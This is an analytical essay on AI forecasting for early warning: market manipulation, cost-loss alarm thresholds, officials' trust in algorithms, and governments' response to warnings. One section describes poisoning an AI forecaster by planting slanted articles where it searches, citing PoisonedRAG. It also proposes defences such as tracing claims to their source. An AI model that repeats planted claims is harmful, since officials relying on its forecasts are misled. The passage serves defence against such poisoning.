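Questions about AI risk would be even easier to dispute. Whether AI was responsible for a water shortage might depend on one security firm's report, and the AI's developer would have an interest in its conclusions. Traders would allow for this. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI-assisted attack, but only a 50 per cent chance that investigators would blame AI if it happened. The contract should then trade at about 10 cents on the dollar, half what the true risk implies, even without manipulation. A developer could lower the price further by making investigators more cautious about blaming AI.

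An agency that sponsors such a market should therefore name several independent sources for settling it, including at least one that the developer doesn't pay. It could also ask separately about the water shortage and its cause, since the shortage would be much easier to confirm.

Polymarket banned the accounts involved in threatening Fabian and said it would give their details to the authorities. Senator Chris Murphy called for an end to markets on government action, according to ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny*. He and other senators also urged the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of such markets, to crack down on contracts tied to assassinations and deaths. A ban like Murphy's would remove bets on whether a government will restrict an AI model, but probably not bets on whether criminals will attack a utility. Earlier restrictions have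 had mixed results. New York's 1908 law against professional bookmaking reduced election betting for a few years, but the market peaked in 1916.

### When the other traders are AI systems

AI could make it much harder to keep a market price wrong. A person won't spend days on research to earn $163, but an AI forecaster that costs between 60 cents and $8 per question could check thousands of markets every morning. The Preseen developer who made almost $2 million on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that his system had already made the easy profits there and that similar systems were now competing for what was left. His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting systems would soon dominate sites like Kalshi.

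Automated traders haven't always prevented manipulation. Bots already accounted for a large share of trading on Manifold when Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated prices there as an experiment, but the effects still lasted. Those bots were probably much simpler than today's AI forecasters.

A bigger problem is that many AI forecasters rely heavily on market prices. Suppose one gives 80 per cent weight to the price and 20 per cent to its own estimate. If a manipulator lowers the price from 5 to 2 cents and the forecaster's own estimate is still 5 per cent, its combined forecast is 2.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5), so it would buy only until the price reached 2.6 cents. Ten such systems would also stop buying near 2.6 cents if they all kept 2 cents as their reference price, but if they kept updating it, the price might rise back towards 5 cents. An office that consults both the market and such a forecaster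 could mistake one manipulated price for two independent forecasts.

### Planting sources for a language model to read

A manipulator can also influence an AI forecaster by publishing false or slanted material where the forecaster will search. Unlike manipulating a market, this doesn't require him to bet, so he loses no money when the disaster happens.

Language models repeat planted claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time when asked about them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) added five misleading texts per question to a collection of millions, and models that searched the collection gave the planted answer about 90 per cent of the time. Both tests concerned factual answers and used older models, so they don't show how far a planted article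 would shift a current model's probability forecast.

Planted claims are more effective when they are repeated. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5 per cent and finds a report that the utilities have fixed their software, and that such a report is three times as likely to appear if there will be no attack as if there will be one. Bayes' rule lowers the forecast to about 1.7 per cent. If the forecaster finds the claim on three websites and treats them as independent, the forecast falls to about 0.2 per cent. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cited 212 sources, but a long list offers little protection if many of the sources copied one press release.

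An office can guard against manipulation by having software trace each claim to its original source and count each source only once. It can then repeat the forecast, leaving out a different major source each time. If removing one company's statements raises the estimated risk from 2 to 5 per cent over many runs, an analyst should check those statements before anyone relies on the lower figure. The office could also run a second forecaster that reads only a fixed list of sources, such as official incident reports and established newspapers. This forecaster would be harder to manipulate but would miss a true warning on an unknown engineer's blog, so the office should investigate large differences between the two forecasts instead of always trusting the second.

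## Turning a probability into an alarm in time to act

An office may trust its forecast of a 5 per cent chance that hackers will use AI to shut down a water utility this year and still not know whether to raise an alarm. The decision also depends on what acting would cost, how much harm it would prevent and whether there is time to do it.

### When acting is worth the cost

Weather forecasters have long used the cost-loss rule. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average whenever the probability of the loss is above C/L. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each spend an hour running to help the shepherd boy, together they lose $60 of work. A wolf would kill three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent.

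This version assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share e, the rule becomes

act if p > C / (e × L)

Suppose patching a utility's software costs $20,000, a successful attack would cost $1 million, and patching works half the time. Patching is then worthwhile if the forecast probability of a successful attack is above $20,000 / (0.5 × $1 million), or 4 per cent. At a forecast of 5 per cent, patching prevents $25,000 in losses on average, which is more than it costs, but at 3 per cent it prevents only $15,000.

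An official can't apply the rule without a probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents British policymakers with five possible futures, partly to provide early warnings, but it deliberately gives no likelihoods.

Setting the alarm threshold also requires an estimate of the loss, which is hardest to make for the worst dangers. If a $10 billion measure had a 50 per cent chance of preventing a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would be worth taking once the probability of the catastrophe passed 0.2 per cent. Ordinary forecasting scores barely test probabilities that small, and they are the cheapest for a market manipulator to push down.

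### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose the office watches 10,000 situations a year and 1 per cent of them are dangerous. Its system catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 80 | 495 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14 per cent, are real. Acting on every alarm is still worthwhile, because 14 per cent is well above the 4 per cent threshold. Patching after every alarm would cost $11.5 million and prevent $40 million of damage.

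The same system becomes useless if the danger is rare enough. If one situation in 1,000 were dangerous, only 1.6 per cent of alarms would be real, and patching would cost more than it saved. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. Warnings beat never acting only if

H / F > (r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − s) / s)

where H is the share of dangers the system catches, F the share of harmless cases it flags, s the base rate and r the action threshold. Here H/F is 16. It has to exceed about 4 when 1 per cent of situations are dangerous, but about 42 when 0.1 per cent are.

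That condition concerns average losses, and a government may care more about avoiding a ruinous loss. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes about one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the system flagged 8 per cent of harmless days, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest when it flagged 23 per cent. An AI catastrophe wouldn't fit his model's assumption that events are independent and repeat often, but the example shows why someone who fears the worst case might reasonably accept more false alarms.

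People don't always tolerate false alarms. If 14 per cent of alarms are correct, there is about a one in three chance that a utility's first seven will all be false, and its manager may well ignore the eighth. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss model by assuming that fewer people comply when warnings are often wrong. In the simplest version, where protection is cheap and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, the best threshold is 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

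An office that used the same 58 per cent threshold for AI might never issue a warning, because few forecasts of a rare disaster get that high. Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold helps little with rare events, typically cutting costs by less than 5 per cent when users are intolerant of false alarms. They also assumed the shape of their compliance curves, and they say the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is not well understood.

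### Graded alerts and a second check

Graded alerts give each action its own probability threshold, so the office can match the request to the forecast.

| Action | Cost | Share of a $1 million loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the logs for intruders | $500 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Patch the software | $20,000 | 50% | 4% |
| Switch to manual control | $200,000 | 80% | 25% |

These figures are invented, and each threshold considers its action in isolation. A utility that had already patched would need a higher forecast before switching to manual control. The advantage of having several alarm levels is that a false alarm at the lowest one wastes $500 and an hour of someone's time, which people forgive more easily than a needless shutdown.

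A second check can show which alarms deserve a stronger response. Suppose another system, with the same error rates but independent errors, examines the 575 alarms. It confirms 64 of the 80 real ones and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. Of the 486 alarms it rejects, 16 (3.3 per cent) are real. That is just below the threshold for patching but well above the one for checking logs.

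The improvement depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If the second system repeated half of the first's false alarms, only 21 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be real. Two language models that read the same news would probably share many of their false alarms, so an engineer who inspects the pumps would be a better second check.

### Seven months from High to Critical

A forecast can cross the threshold for an alarm and still come too late to act on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, grades models by the harm they could do. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High risk in cybersecurity for the first time. On 1 September, 208 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them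 without a person guiding each step.

| Response in 2026 | Clock starts | Takes effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security | 6 August, when it can't rule out Critical | 7 August | 1 day |
| US export-control order on Anthropic's models | 9 June, when Fable 5 goes public | 12 June | 3 days |
| Illinois law requiring AI audits | July, when it is signed | 2028, when audits begin | at least 17 months |

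These response times are measured from different starting points. The US government may have been worried about Anthropic's models before 9 June, and the Illinois figure leaves out the time it took to write and pass the law. Even so, a company or a government with existing powers can respond several times between one risk level and the next, while the wait for the Illinois audits to start is more than twice as long as the gap between High and Critical.

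A fast response can give people time to prepare a slower one. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back a larger run until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements. Outsiders had less time. OpenAI told the public on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that Astra might be Critical, and released it 27 days later, on 3 September. A utility could disconnect its pumps from the internet in that time, but it couldn't patch flaws that nobody had found yet.

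Each response therefore needs its own trigger, set early enough to leave time for it. A legislature that wants audits running before models reach Critical has to act before they reach High. But the time between one pair of levels is weak evidence about the time between the next pair, which could be much shorter.

An office also has to decide whether to act on today's forecast or wait for a better one. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to this choice. Suppose today's forecast is 10 per cent and patching now would gain a utility $30,000 on average, after the cost of the patch. In a month, a better forecast will be either 40 per cent (a one in four chance) or zero. If patching would still work half the time by then, waiting is worth $45,000, because the utility usually avoids a pointless patch. If it would work only 30 per cent of the time, waiting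 is worth $25,000 and the utility should patch now. These figures assume no attack during the month.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Meetings to decide on a response also use up lead time. Humanitarian agencies reduce this delay through anticipatory action, agreeing on the forecast, the trigger level, the response and the money before an emergency. When the forecast passes the trigger, they release the money without a new decision.

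The UN's World Food Programme tried this in Bangladesh in July 2020 with two triggers, according to the Center for Global Development, a research group. The first started preparations ten days before a predicted one-in-five-year flood. The second sent cash to more than 23,000 very poor households five days before the peak. Pople, Hill and colleagues found in *The importance of being early* that the cash reduced asset losses and left households better off during the flood and three months later, and that receiving it even one day earlier helped.

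*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early money does more good than the same money later. It randomly assigned 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive cash around the time of a flood or at least a month after it. A few weeks after the flood, the early group was 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet and had fewer symptoms of depression. The two groups were about equally well off once both had been paid.

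Even a trigger agreed in advance can leave very little time. In Nepal, the river forecast reached the trigger on 8 October 2022, the flood peaked the next day, and the first payments went out on 11 October. The study couldn't measure the cost of false alarms, because it chose both groups before floods that did happen.

Acting early seems to help most when people can do something beforehand that they can't do afterwards. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) reviews several such cases. Early cash helped poorer herders in Mongolia keep their animals alive through an extreme winter, and let households in Nigeria reinforce their shelters before a flood. In Somalia, a single payment of $210 before a drought reduced livestock losses, but three payments of $70 did not. A warning office might likewise do more good by paying for all of a utility's software patches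 at once than by spreading the money over a year.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI developers have their own triggers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. If a model reaches a defined capability, the developer must respond in a specified way. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. When Astra approached the Critical level 32 months later, the company paused some work within a day, which is roughly how a trigger agreed in advance should work.

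The trigger required stronger safeguards but didn't prevent release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If very few of Astra's users are hackers, most of the people the safeguards block could be innocent.

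A developer also has a reason to set its thresholds too high. Suppose a pause would cost it $100 million and have a 50 per cent chance of preventing $5 billion of harm. The threshold for pausing should be a 4 per cent probability of that harm. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold would be 40 per cent.

Developers can also change their thresholds later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. Where the developer had published an account of its changes, 64 per cent of the changes couldn't be properly identified from that account, and 30 per cent weren't mentioned even in general terms.

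One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI "substantially accelerating" research progress, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version dropped the example and compared progress with "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Outsiders can check whether progress has doubled, but the company would have to decide what counts as "substantially" when the time comes, and a trigger is supposed to settle that in advance.

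Anthropic's older policy promised to keep a list of worrying capabilities that didn't yet have exact thresholds. According to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company planned to set those thresholds in a later version. Zhu found that version 3.0 removed the promise and that Anthropic's account of the changes didn't mention the removal.

Zhu's exact percentages need caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. The models' answers often differed on whether an account had fully disclosed a change. They matched much better on whether commitments had become weaker, and other models found a similar share of weakenings. Some of the weakenings may have been sensible, since a threshold written in 2023 can turn out to measure the wrong thing. An outside body could hold the thresholds and approve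 changes, so that a developer couldn't loosen one just as its next model approached it.

### Too many alarms

Fixed triggers can also cause overreaction. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, describes the response to the eruption of an Icelandic volcano in April 2010. International guidance was that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash at any concentration, so the authorities closed much of northern Europe's airspace. Flights fell by more than 80 per cent in three days, and the closure cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities replaced the single rule with three zones based on ash concentration, in effect a graded alert.

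Meyer also discusses the 2009 swine flu outbreak, when the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus correctly but was slow to recognise and explain that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu. Many countries overreacted. He argues that health bodies focused on disease and gave too little weight to the economic and political harm their measures could cause. An AI security office could make the same mistake if it carefully estimated the loss it was trying to prevent but barely considered the harm from its own response. Meyer studied only six cases, half of them overreactions, and he presents his explanations as hypotheses.

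He argues more broadly that people who study only missed warnings tend to recommend more warnings and faster action. That can lead first to wasteful overreaction and then to paralysis, when there are more warnings than anyone can handle. AI forecasts make this more likely because an office can now produce thousands of them quickly and at low cost.

Suppose the office in the earlier example can investigate only 200 of its 575 alarms. If it picks them at random, it will find about 28 of the 100 real dangers. With the independent second check, it would have 89 confirmed alarms, few enough to investigate them all, and would find 64 of the dangers.

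## Whether officials trust forecasts made by machines

Officials may not believe a machine's forecasts even when the alarms based on them are set at the right level. Experiments on whether people accept advice from algorithms have produced apparently conflicting results. In some, people avoid algorithms that would have helped them, and in others they prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

### After people see a model fail

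*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They estimated how well past students had done compared with classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A model built from the same kind of data made its own estimates. Before the paid round, some participants practised on 15 students and learned the right answers, some saw how the model did on 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus.

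People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own estimates). Across the five experiments, 741 people saw how both the model and a human forecaster performed. The model did better for 83 per cent of them, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect of seeing the model's results was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the largest.

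In the largest experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Confidence in the model averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 3.34 among those who had seen the model's results. Seeing their own results barely affected people's confidence in themselves (2.92 against 2.78), although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. People may have lost confidence in the model partly because they expected too much of it. Those who had seen no results expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right.

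Even a perfectly calibrated AI forecaster would also look wrong quite often. If it correctly gave 50 independent dangers a 10 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one would happen is 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). An official who remembered the low forecast for that danger might well count it as a mistake.

### Before they see it fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and makes a final estimate, and the researchers calculate

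weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 50 per cent, is advised 10 per cent and ends at 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, while ignoring it would be a weight of 0. In each experiment everyone received the same number, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

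| Task | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in the music charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The gaps in the photograph and matchmaking tasks were a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the matchmaking result had expected people to prefer human advice. But participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. The best policy was to adopt its answer outright, but on average people moved about a third of the way toward it.

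The two sets of results are consistent after accounting for what the participants had seen and whose judgement the algorithm was competing with. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without a practice round, 88 per cent of participants bet on the model when the alternative was another participant, and 66 per cent did when the alternative was themselves. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no results also either preferred the model or had no clear preference. So people seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, and less willing when it competes with their own opinion.

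Officials usually have their own opinions. Logg and colleagues also compared how 70 US national-security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and 301 members of the public used advice when making forecasts. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, about 0.6 standard deviations less than the public did. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

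That test had only three forecasting questions, and on one of them the advice was poor. It gave a 12 per cent chance that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. Anyone who started above 12 per cent and moved towards the advice became less accurate. With different questions, the professionals' reluctance to follow the advice might have looked like good judgement.

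### Trusting the machine too much

People can also accept a machine's answer when they should question it, which researchers call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both this error and aversion to AI in a national-security setting. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from a human or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most.

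The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't show where officials fall on the curve. If the pattern holds for officials, one who has just started using a chatbot may be more likely to accept a bad forecast than a colleague who has never tried one. A 2025 experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces.

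Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine accidents involving Tesla's autopilot, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences, and conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment closer to the work of a warning office. Participants received a warning from an AI system in a simulated nuclear crisis, much like the one faced by Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile alert to be false. The summary presents the results as evidence that participants relied too much on the AI system.

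### The forecasts US analysts didn't use

The best evidence on what officials do with accurate forecasts outside a laboratory comes from the US intelligence agencies. In 2010 they launched a prediction market on their classified network, in which staff traded points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market before its funding ended in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, also found nobody who knew of any attempt to put forecasts from polls like those in the ACE tournament into finished reports.

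Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and intelligence professionals who knew about these projects, and sorted their answers under five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Lack of interest: decision-makers didn't find numerical probabilities useful | 56% |
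| Perceived efficacy: people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Ease of use: the platforms took too much time or effort | 8% |
| Opacity: people couldn't see how the forecasts came about | 8% |

The evidence for the top three is fairly good, but it doesn't rule out the other two. The shares come mainly from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which invites answers about budgets and sponsors. Each 8 per cent represents only two people. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded perceptions, which could be wrong, and that their interviewees may not be typical.

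One interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 per cent. That is true for an official who has no plan for responding to either level of risk. But a utility that had agreed to switch to manual control at 25 per cent would act on a 40 per cent forecast and not on a 20 per cent one. Some of officials' lack of interest in forecasts may therefore come from having no agreed thresholds.

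A language-model forecaster would remove some of these obstacles, since it needs no crowd and can explain its answer. But it wouldn't make using the forecasts anyone's job, and it might worry the people whose work it checks. One interviewee suspected that mid-level officials disliked the earlier platforms because the platforms would record who had been wrong. Putting a machine's forecast beside every analyst's would create a similar record.

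Many interviewees thought that a senior official who demanded the forecasts would solve much of the problem. When asked, 60 per cent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

### What overriding a forecast costs

Officials may use a machine's forecast more readily if they can change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An office might therefore let officials move each forecast by up to two percentage points.

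For rare dangers, however, two points is a lot. In the earlier example, a utility should patch its software if the risk of a successful attack is above 4 per cent. If the machine correctly forecasts 5 per cent and an official lowers it to 3, the utility won't patch and will lose $5,000 on average. Across 300 utilities, the same adjustment would cost $1.5 million.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint, tested whether adding human judgement improves on a strong model. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more. The human forecasters were 346 people with management experience, who divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with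 business-school training, who each ranked all 30 projects.

| Forecaster | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |

Adding the best investor's ranking to the model's made it worse. But Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings afterwards, so nobody overrode the model during the study. An investor who could read the model's analysis might have changed only the rankings where she knew something the model didn't. The best model's lead over the best investor also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

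The comparison also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which model had done best before they combined it with a person. But an office has to choose its forecaster in advance. In a second test on 26 other projects, the models' ranking correlated only moderately with their ranking in the first test (0.54).

The managers did much better on another measure. Their top five picks raised 85 per cent as much money as the five most successful projects, against 50 per cent for the best investor's picks. They ranked the ordinary projects badly but spotted the big successes. For a warning office, finding the few serious dangers likewise matters more than ranking the minor ones correctly.

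Forecasting the results of thirty crowdfunding projects is also very different from issuing a security warning. Everyone read the same summaries, nobody was hiding information the investors might have had, and the results arrived within weeks. Kickstarter backers don't change their plans to defeat a forecast, as hackers might. The model had presumably learned from a lot of text about what consumers like, and there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks on water systems.

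The study is good evidence against letting people adjust a forecast just because it feels wrong, but it has little bearing on cases where an engineer raises a forecast because she knows of a flaw that isn't in any public document. An office can find out whether such changes help by recording and scoring both the original forecast and the changed one.

Analysts should write down their own estimates before they see the machine's. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research showing that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while making the crowd's combined judgement worse. If ten analysts all start from a machine forecast of 5 per cent, their average may add little to that forecast.

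### Whether written reasons help

Some officials say they need reasons before they can use a probability. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that readers of intelligence struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. Another said that people tend to discount a forecast when they don't get the methodology. When asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know about the method, and some wanted to know who the forecasters were. These answers show what officials would like to read, but not whether reasons would make them trust a forecast or whether they would trust the right ones more.

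Csaszar and colleagues see written analysis as an advantage of AI because other people can inspect and challenge it, unlike a manager's gut feeling. But every model in their tournament had to write an analysis before choosing, including those whose predictions were much worse than Gemini's. So a reader could not identify the good forecasts by whether they came with an analysis, and would have had to look for mistakes in the analyses themselves.

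Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office issues 100 warnings, 80 based on sound forecasts and 20 on faulty ones. When officials see only a number, they accept half of each kind, or 40 sound warnings and 10 faulty ones. If written reasons make every warning more persuasive, and officials accept three-quarters of each kind, they accept 60 sound warnings and 15 faulty ones. If the reasons instead expose errors, and officials accept three-quarters of the sound warnings but only a quarter of the faulty ones, they accept 60 and 5. A survey that measured only whether officials trusted the forecasts more would miss most of the difference between these two cases.

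How people receive the reasons for a forecast may matter as much as the reasons themselves. Csaszar and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Camuffo and others in which the design of an AI assistant determined whether people evaluated its advice critically or handed the decision over to it. In another experiment, by Kanis and others, using a language model changed how people thought about a business problem but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time, as officials handling an alarm usually are.

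An agency could test its staff with forecasts on questions that have been settled but whose answers the staff don't know. It would plant errors in some of the forecasts, such as an outdated source or a wrong base rate. Half the staff would see each forecast with its reasons, and the other half would see only the number. If showing the reasons raised acceptance of the flawed forecasts as much as of the sound ones, the agency should have someone check the reasoning before it reaches a minister.

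### An 11 per cent chance, from a machine

Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that people may accept precise numbers more readily from an AI system than from a person. If a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11 per cent chance, people complain that nobody can know the odds so exactly. He thinks they would "eat it up" from an AI, because science fiction has taught them to expect precise numbers from machines. They may also be slower to suspect a machine of political bias.

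Logg and colleagues' results offer some support, since people gave more weight to the same number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. But those experiments didn't compare precise numbers with round ones. Using a formula didn't protect the statistician Nate Silver from complaints about precision. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a Washington Post writer accused his model of "exaggerated, attention-grabbing exactitude", as Dietvorst and colleagues recount. The critics went quiet after the model correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states, but few forecasters can hope to repeat that.

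Alexander himself doubts that AI forecasters will change many minds. He notes that intelligent people who know a lot about technology already repeat claims online that any chatbot could correct in a moment. His movement is working towards a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. When he asked two AI forecasters about such a treaty, one gave it a 1 per cent chance and the other 2.2 per cent. He decided that the question was probably not the kind they were good at, and admitted that this reaction was "a bad look".

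His reason was credible, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and there is little evidence on how well AI systems predict unusual political events. But a minister who disliked a warning about AI could give the same reason, and it would sound just as credible.

Alexander argues, more hopefully, that AI forecasters could earn trust by making some very good calls over many years. An office that warns only of AI disasters would get few chances to do that, so it would do better to have its forecaster also answer questions that officials see settled every month, such as whether a bill will pass or a strike will end. Officials would see the forecaster make mistakes, but they could compare those mistakes with their own.

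## Whether governments act on warnings

Even officials who believe a forecast may not act on it. Most of what researchers know about this warning-response gap comes from wars, massacres and epidemics. They disagree about whether the fault lies mainly with the people who receive warnings or with the people who give them.

### Unwilling officials or unpersuasive warners

Systems that forecast armed conflict rarely lead to timely action, according to Monnier, Benett and colleagues in *Warning Without Response*. They blame limited political will, institutional inertia and unclear responsibility. Governments want more certainty before they spend money on a country that is still at peace, and existing crises take up much of their staff and budgets. Cost alone can't explain the inaction. Monnier and colleagues cite an IMF paper that estimates a return of $26 to $75 on each dollar spent on prevention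 in countries that have not yet had a conflict.

An official can have good personal reasons to wait. A former US intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that someone who acts on a false warning takes the blame personally, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread among colleagues and predecessors. Suppose, for illustration, that an official would lose 10 points of reputation for a needless response and 30 for ignoring a true warning. She should act when the probability is above 10 / (10 + 30), or 25 per cent. If she would lose only 3 of the 30 points because others share the blame, her threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 3), or 77 per cent. She would then ignore a 40 per cent forecast even if she fully believed it.

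The officer adds that many officials have little practice in making decisions based on phrases such as "high confidence", and that usually no single office has the authority to act on a warning. The suggested remedy is to make one person, named by job title, responsible for doing so.

The political scientist Christoph Meyer was puzzled by the claim that governments ignore plenty of good warnings, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*. He wondered whether researchers had overrated the warnings and underrated how hard it is to know whom to believe. Meyer, De Franco and Otto therefore treat a warning as an attempt to persuade in their book *Warning about war*. In its opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), they ask when a warning gets officials to pay attention, change their minds and prepare to act. They say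 this depends on the type of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the warner and the official. They compare warnings from analysts, diplomats, journalists and charities to three governments (the US, the UK and Germany) and three international organisations (the UN, the EU and the OSCE, which works on European security).

Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, lists what the most effective warners had in common. Officials already knew and trusted them, and their earlier analysis had been good. They understood the officials' priorities, shared their broad political outlook and were willing to take professional risks. One of the most successful warnings that Meyer and his co-authors found described how a conflict would look to evangelical Christian voters, as well as how many people would suffer. A language-model forecaster can build up a record of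 good analysis, but it has no long-standing relationships with officials and no career to risk, so a person with those advantages would still have to present its forecast.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If officials lack the will, presenting forecasts better will change little, and governments need clearer duties and better incentives. If warners are unpersuasive, training them could help a lot. Meyer doesn't rule out the first explanation, and advises being sceptical of leaders who say they never noticed a warning.

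Both explanations rely heavily on disasters that happened, which makes governments look worse than they are. Suppose governments receive 100 accurate warnings, act on 50 of them, and prevent the disaster in 40 of those cases. Ten disasters still follow the warnings they acted on, and 50 follow the ones they ignored. A historian who studied only those 60 disasters would find that governments had ignored 83 per cent of the warnings, when they had actually ignored 50 per cent.

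### Six cases

Meyer, De Franco and Otto study the first four events below. The warnings listed for these are well-known examples from a larger number.

| Event | Warning | Who received it | What they did beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide in Rwanda, April 1994 | In January the UN force's commander reported an informant's claim that militias were preparing to kill Tutsi | UN headquarters, then three embassies | Headquarters refused to let him seize the militias' weapons |
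| Mass killing in Darfur, from 2003 | The UN's senior official in Sudan warned that the killing was getting worse | UN and governments, then BBC listeners in March 2004 | The Security Council set a deadline for disarming the militias in July 2004, with the killing well under way |
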